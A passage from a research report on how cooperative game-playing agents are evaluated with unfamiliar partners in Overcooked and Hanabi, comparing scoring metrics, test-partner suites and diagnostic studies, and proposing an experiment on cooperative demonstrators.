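| B | 150 | 30 | 90 | 0.63 |

B has the higher average score because strong partners bring in more points and so dominate the average. A is better for someone who expects to meet both partners equally often and wants the most out of each.

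Wang and colleagues average the ratios using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of them. This makes the result more stable, but it can be misleading about transfer. If an agent's ratios with eight partners are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the interquartile mean is 0.8, although the agent fails completely with a quarter of its partners. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the ratios, which leaves out the same failures.

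Their test partners are programs that earn the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events, so each has different incentives. They choose partners from a large pool so that the best responses to them differ as much as possible, because partners that seem different may have the same best response. They then add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

Wang and colleagues checked these partners against people. They ranked five training methods by their Overcooked scores with human players, ranked them again with each kind of artificial partner, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

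| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These figures overstate how well all three tests agree with the results from human partners, because self-play was one of the five methods and came last every time. Without it, the correlations in Counter Circuit are 1.0 for the *ZSC-Eval* partners, 0.2 for the proxy and −0.8 for the self-play agents. Testing with self-play agents thus ranked the other four methods in nearly the reverse of the order found with people. The *ZSC-Eval* partners still look best, but the evidence is weak, because two unrelated rankings of four methods would have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

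The ratio also showed that the methods came closer to the best possible score with the less skilled half of the partners than with the more skilled half, a difference that raw scores tend to hide. Wang and colleagues suspect that the practice populations contain too few different experts. They also found that scores in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens hardly differ between methods, so a good result there is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

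### Tests for single situations

Knott and colleagues use unit tests instead of an average score. Each test puts the agent in a situation where a person would easily see the right move, and records how often the agent makes it in 50 attempts. In some tests, the kitchen is in an odd state, for example with the agent holding the wrong object. In others, the agent has to respond to its partner, for example by getting out of the way. The hardest tests require memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner is standing still or acting at random, and take over its jobs.

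None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-built planning program passed 86% of the tests of unusual states, 95% of those about the partner and 75% of those meant to require memory, so the tests are not unreasonably hard.

Knott and colleagues used these tests to study whether human recordings could also supply starting positions for practice. The learner practised as usual, but each game began from a situation that two people had once reached. This raised the test results but not the average reward with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half planning programs. The average reward stayed the same when the practice partner was a clone and fell when it was a planning program.

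The reverse happened when Knott and colleagues replaced a practice group of 20 clones with 10 clones and 10 planning programs. Average reward rose considerably, while the test results barely moved. They point out that the held-out partners were the same half-and-half mixture, so the agent had already practiced with both types of partner, though not with these individuals.

Knott and colleagues' unit tests leave out situations in which more than one move is reasonable, such as fetching either an onion or a plate when the partner's hands are empty. Those are the situations in which conventions matter, so an agent could pass every test and still coordinate badly with a sensible partner who follows different ones.

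### Hidden proxies and public teammates

Dizdarević and colleagues keep their Hanabi proxies on a server and register the test games, because researchers who can download the test partners can keep adjusting an agent until it plays well with those particular partners. They also paired the proxies with the original clones to check that human conventions had survived the further training. In three-player games, every combination of two clones and one proxy reached a median score of at least 17.

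Hiding the proxies keeps the test fair, but they still represent only one community of players. Without a written guide to the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs did about as well as off-belief learning with the proxies, but scored almost ten points more with the convention bot.

*JaxAHT* (2026) takes the opposite approach and publishes a large suite of teammates, along with software that trains agents fast enough for large comparisons. The teammates are hand-written programs, trained agents and, in some games, programs based on human play. The researchers compared methods on a food-gathering game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi, giving each method the same amount of practice. They tried up to 140 settings of each method per task and chose the best with a separate group of teammates, so that no method was tuned on the final test.

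No method was consistently the best. Fictitious Co-Play was among the three strongest overall, even though later methods were designed to fix its weaknesses, and *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons gave methods less equal resources than its own did. Every method's score depended heavily on its settings, so researchers can easily make their own method come out ahead by tuning it more carefully than the others.

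A method called COLE did best with teammates from ordinary self-play, probably because its practice partners resembled them. A suite with more such teammates would have ranked it higher. Chirra and colleagues object to suites of this kind because teammates can be varied and held out without resembling anyone the agent will actually meet. The objection applies less to the teammate programs based on human play, but an average over the whole suite still depends on how many teammates of each type it contains.

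### An unreliable denominator

*JaxAHT* also divides each score by an estimate of the best score achievable with that teammate. To make these estimates, the researchers trained a new agent with each teammate alone, tested all these agents with all the teammates, and kept the highest score for each teammate. Some estimates were too low, since agents from the main comparison, which had practised with many partners, beat them. Evidently some teammates are hard to learn from, and an agent that has already learned the game with other partners has an advantage. The researchers raised the estimates to the highest scores any agent had reached, but the true maximum may be higher still.

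This error inflates the ratios and can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose the best possible score is 200 with an easy teammate and 100 with a difficult one, but training from scratch with the difficult one reaches only 50. Agent C scores 160 and 40, and agent D scores 190 and 30. With the true maxima, D has the higher average ratio, 0.625 to 0.60. With the estimated ones, C has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.775, because the error doubles the weight of the difficult teammate. *ZSC-Eval* also trains its best responses by reinforcement learning, so it may have the same problem.

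A partner's score with its own copy is no safe substitute, since Chirra and colleagues' hybrids beat that score with the convention bot.

### New teammates and new kitchens

An agent may meet a new partner in a place it knows or in one it doesn't. Jing and colleagues test these cases separately on Overcooked V2. In one track, sequence models play with unseen teammates in familiar kitchens, and in the other, both the teammates and the kitchens are new. These are the average scores:

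| Agent | New teammates | New teammates and kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on learning histories | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Model trained on expert actions | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Model trained to maximise reward from the same data | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random play | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The differences in the first column are much smaller than the spread of results, and all three models do worse than random play when the kitchen also changes.

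The random player's average score of about 8 comes almost entirely from its teammates. Jing and colleagues' hand-written teammates belong to four families, from nearly helpless to self-sufficient. In one kitchen, the models from the first two rows and the random player all scored exactly 40 with the most self-sufficient family and exactly 0 with the least self-sufficient, so the score there depended only on the teammate.

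The second track changes both the teammates and the kitchen, so either could cause a failure. The first track helps separate the two causes, but it uses different kitchens, which may be easier or harder. A full design would also test agents with familiar teammates in new kitchens. If an agent fails there too, it has trouble with the kitchen rather than with strangers.

### Unfamiliar positions or clashing conventions

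Gessler and colleagues argue that low cross-play scores in the original Overcooked occur mostly because partners with slightly different habits bring the agent into positions it has never seen. They consider this a simpler explanation than the usual one, which is that the agent and its partner have incompatible conventions.

A variation on the cat-and-dog game illustrates the difference. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, an odd number means one animal and an even number means the other, so Bob doesn't need an agreement with her. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other runs, because each Bob knew only the bulbs his own Alice had lit in training. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right with all the self-play Alices.

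To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let ten agents play each other, saved every tenth position, and used these positions as starting points for further training. The agents still practised only with their own copies, so no two of them could work out a convention together. The table shows average scores between different agents, and in brackets how far these fell short of self-play:

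| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | With varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 (118) | 198 (71) |
| Forced Coordination | 138 (61) | 193 (8) |
| Counter Circuit | 59 (104) | 140 (44) |

Unfamiliar positions explain nearly all of the shortfall in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, much of it remains, possibly in part because of clashing conventions. The experiment is more useful for diagnosing the shortfall than for fixing it, because the starting positions came from games with the same agents later used as test partners, and such positions aren't available for a real stranger.

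If Gessler and colleagues are right, much of the Overcooked evidence in this report is about how well agents handle unfamiliar positions rather than whether they agree on conventions. That would explain why remedies as different as clones, half-trained partners and thousands of different kitchens have worked there, since all of them show the learner more positions. It would also strengthen the rival explanation of Carroll and colleagues' results, that clones help because they are erratic rather than because they are human-like.

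Training with varied starting positions works less well in Overcooked V2. In one kitchen, where a cook may have to give up points to learn the recipe, agents trained this way averaged 156 points with copies of themselves and −17 with each other.

### When one partner does the work

The score in a common-payoff game belongs to the team, so an agent can get a high one by leaving the work to somebody else. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. If $\text{add}(a)$ is the set of facts that an action makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ the set that must be true before it can happen, an action by player $j$ and a later one by player $i$ are interdependent when

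$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k})$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The handover is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks didn't just pass it back and forth.

The study recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by four methods. MEP is the maximum-entropy population method, FCP is Fictitious Co-Play, and HSP trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences. Each cook can make soup alone in Counter Circuit but not in Forced Coordination. The last column for each kitchen shows the share of the person's attempted handovers that the agent did not take up.

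| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, MEP had the second-highest score but the fewest constructive handovers, and score and handovers were only weakly correlated across games ($r = 0.19$). The correlation was strong in Forced Coordination ($r = 0.81$), but this largely reflects the kitchen's layout, which requires three onions and a plate to cross the counter for each soup. The averages there come to one constructive handover for every five points. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, that is four handovers per soup, the same number the layout requires.

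The failure in Counter Circuit was clearer with a scripted partner that only put onions on the counter and left the cooking to the agent. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and scored zero. With human partners, HSP had scored 41 and FCP 23, presumably because people stop waiting for the agent and do its job themselves.

A team with a low count may still be working well together, because the measure only counts objects that change hands. A cook who steps aside or looks after the other pot gets no credit. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers during training, handovers rose but the score stayed about the same. Small differences also deserve caution, because some counts changed between versions of the study. The 2025 preprint by Biswas, Palod and colleagues gives 8.0 constructive handovers for the best COLE team in Counter Circuit, while the published study gives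 3.79.

### A protocol for cooperative demonstrators

None of these tests was designed to find out whether cooperative demonstrators produce agents that cooperate with strangers. A suitable experiment needs a game in which conventions, skill and willingness all matter and can vary separately. One option is a ring-shaped kitchen where two cooks block each other unless they follow a convention about which direction to walk. Each onion that reaches a pot earns both cooks 6 points, and the cook who fetched it loses 8. If each cook fetches ten onions, both end with 40 points, but if one fetches ten and the other none, the first ends with −20 and the second with 60.

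The demonstrators would be programs that all walk clockwise at the same speed. The cooperative ones fetch onions as long as their partner does. Researchers would record three archives with the same number of demonstrated moves:

- cooperative demonstrators playing with each other;
- cooperative demonstrators playing with a mixture of cooperators and free riders, where only the cooperative players' moves count as training data;
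- a mixture of cooperators and free riders playing with each other, where everyone's moves count.

Comparing the first two archives shows whether the partners the demonstrators met matter, and comparing the last two shows whether the demonstrators themselves matter. Simply comparing cooperative with mixed demonstrators would not separate these two effects. A clone and a best response to a clone would be trained from each archive, in about ten runs each, and the baseline would be a self-play agent trained without recordings.

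The twelve types of test partner walk clockwise or anticlockwise, act at normal speed or with a delay, and fetch onions always, conditionally or never. The researchers first report results for the clockwise, normal-speed partner that always fetches onions, then for the four types that differ from it in one respect. They use the other seven, which differ in two or three respects, to test whether the difficulties add up. The partners stay on a server, and the researchers register the analysis before any agent plays.

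Best-response proximity can reward free riding here, because the best response to a partner who always fetches is to fetch nothing and collect 60 points. The main score should be the pair's total with willing partners and the agent's own payoff with free riders. Results for every partner type should include both players' payoffs and the number of onions each fetched. An idle agent should also play every partner, to show how much of the score the partner earns alone. The denominators for best-response proximity should be the best results any agent has reached, including agents that practised with many partners.

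In half the runs, agents would practise from varied starting positions, generated with programs that aren't used in the test. If this closes the gap with anticlockwise partners, the gap was due only to unfamiliar positions. If the gap remains, the agents are probably keeping to their own direction, which clashes with their partners' convention.

Clones trained on the first archive should do well with willing clockwise partners but have no reliable way to respond to a free rider. The second archive at least includes examples of a cooperator who stops fetching. If clones trained on it do better with free riders and no worse with willing partners, it would be worth recording more good cooperators with uncooperative partners.

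Tests with people would come last, since people differ in all three respects. The study that Simmons and colleagues have planned for their spacecraft game is a good model. Each of 100 participants will play ten times alone and ten times with each of four kinds of agent, and the analysis will compare the results with each agent to that person's own baseline. The study will also test whether the agents' ranking with simulated partners holds with people, which Simmons and colleagues note researchers rarely check directly.
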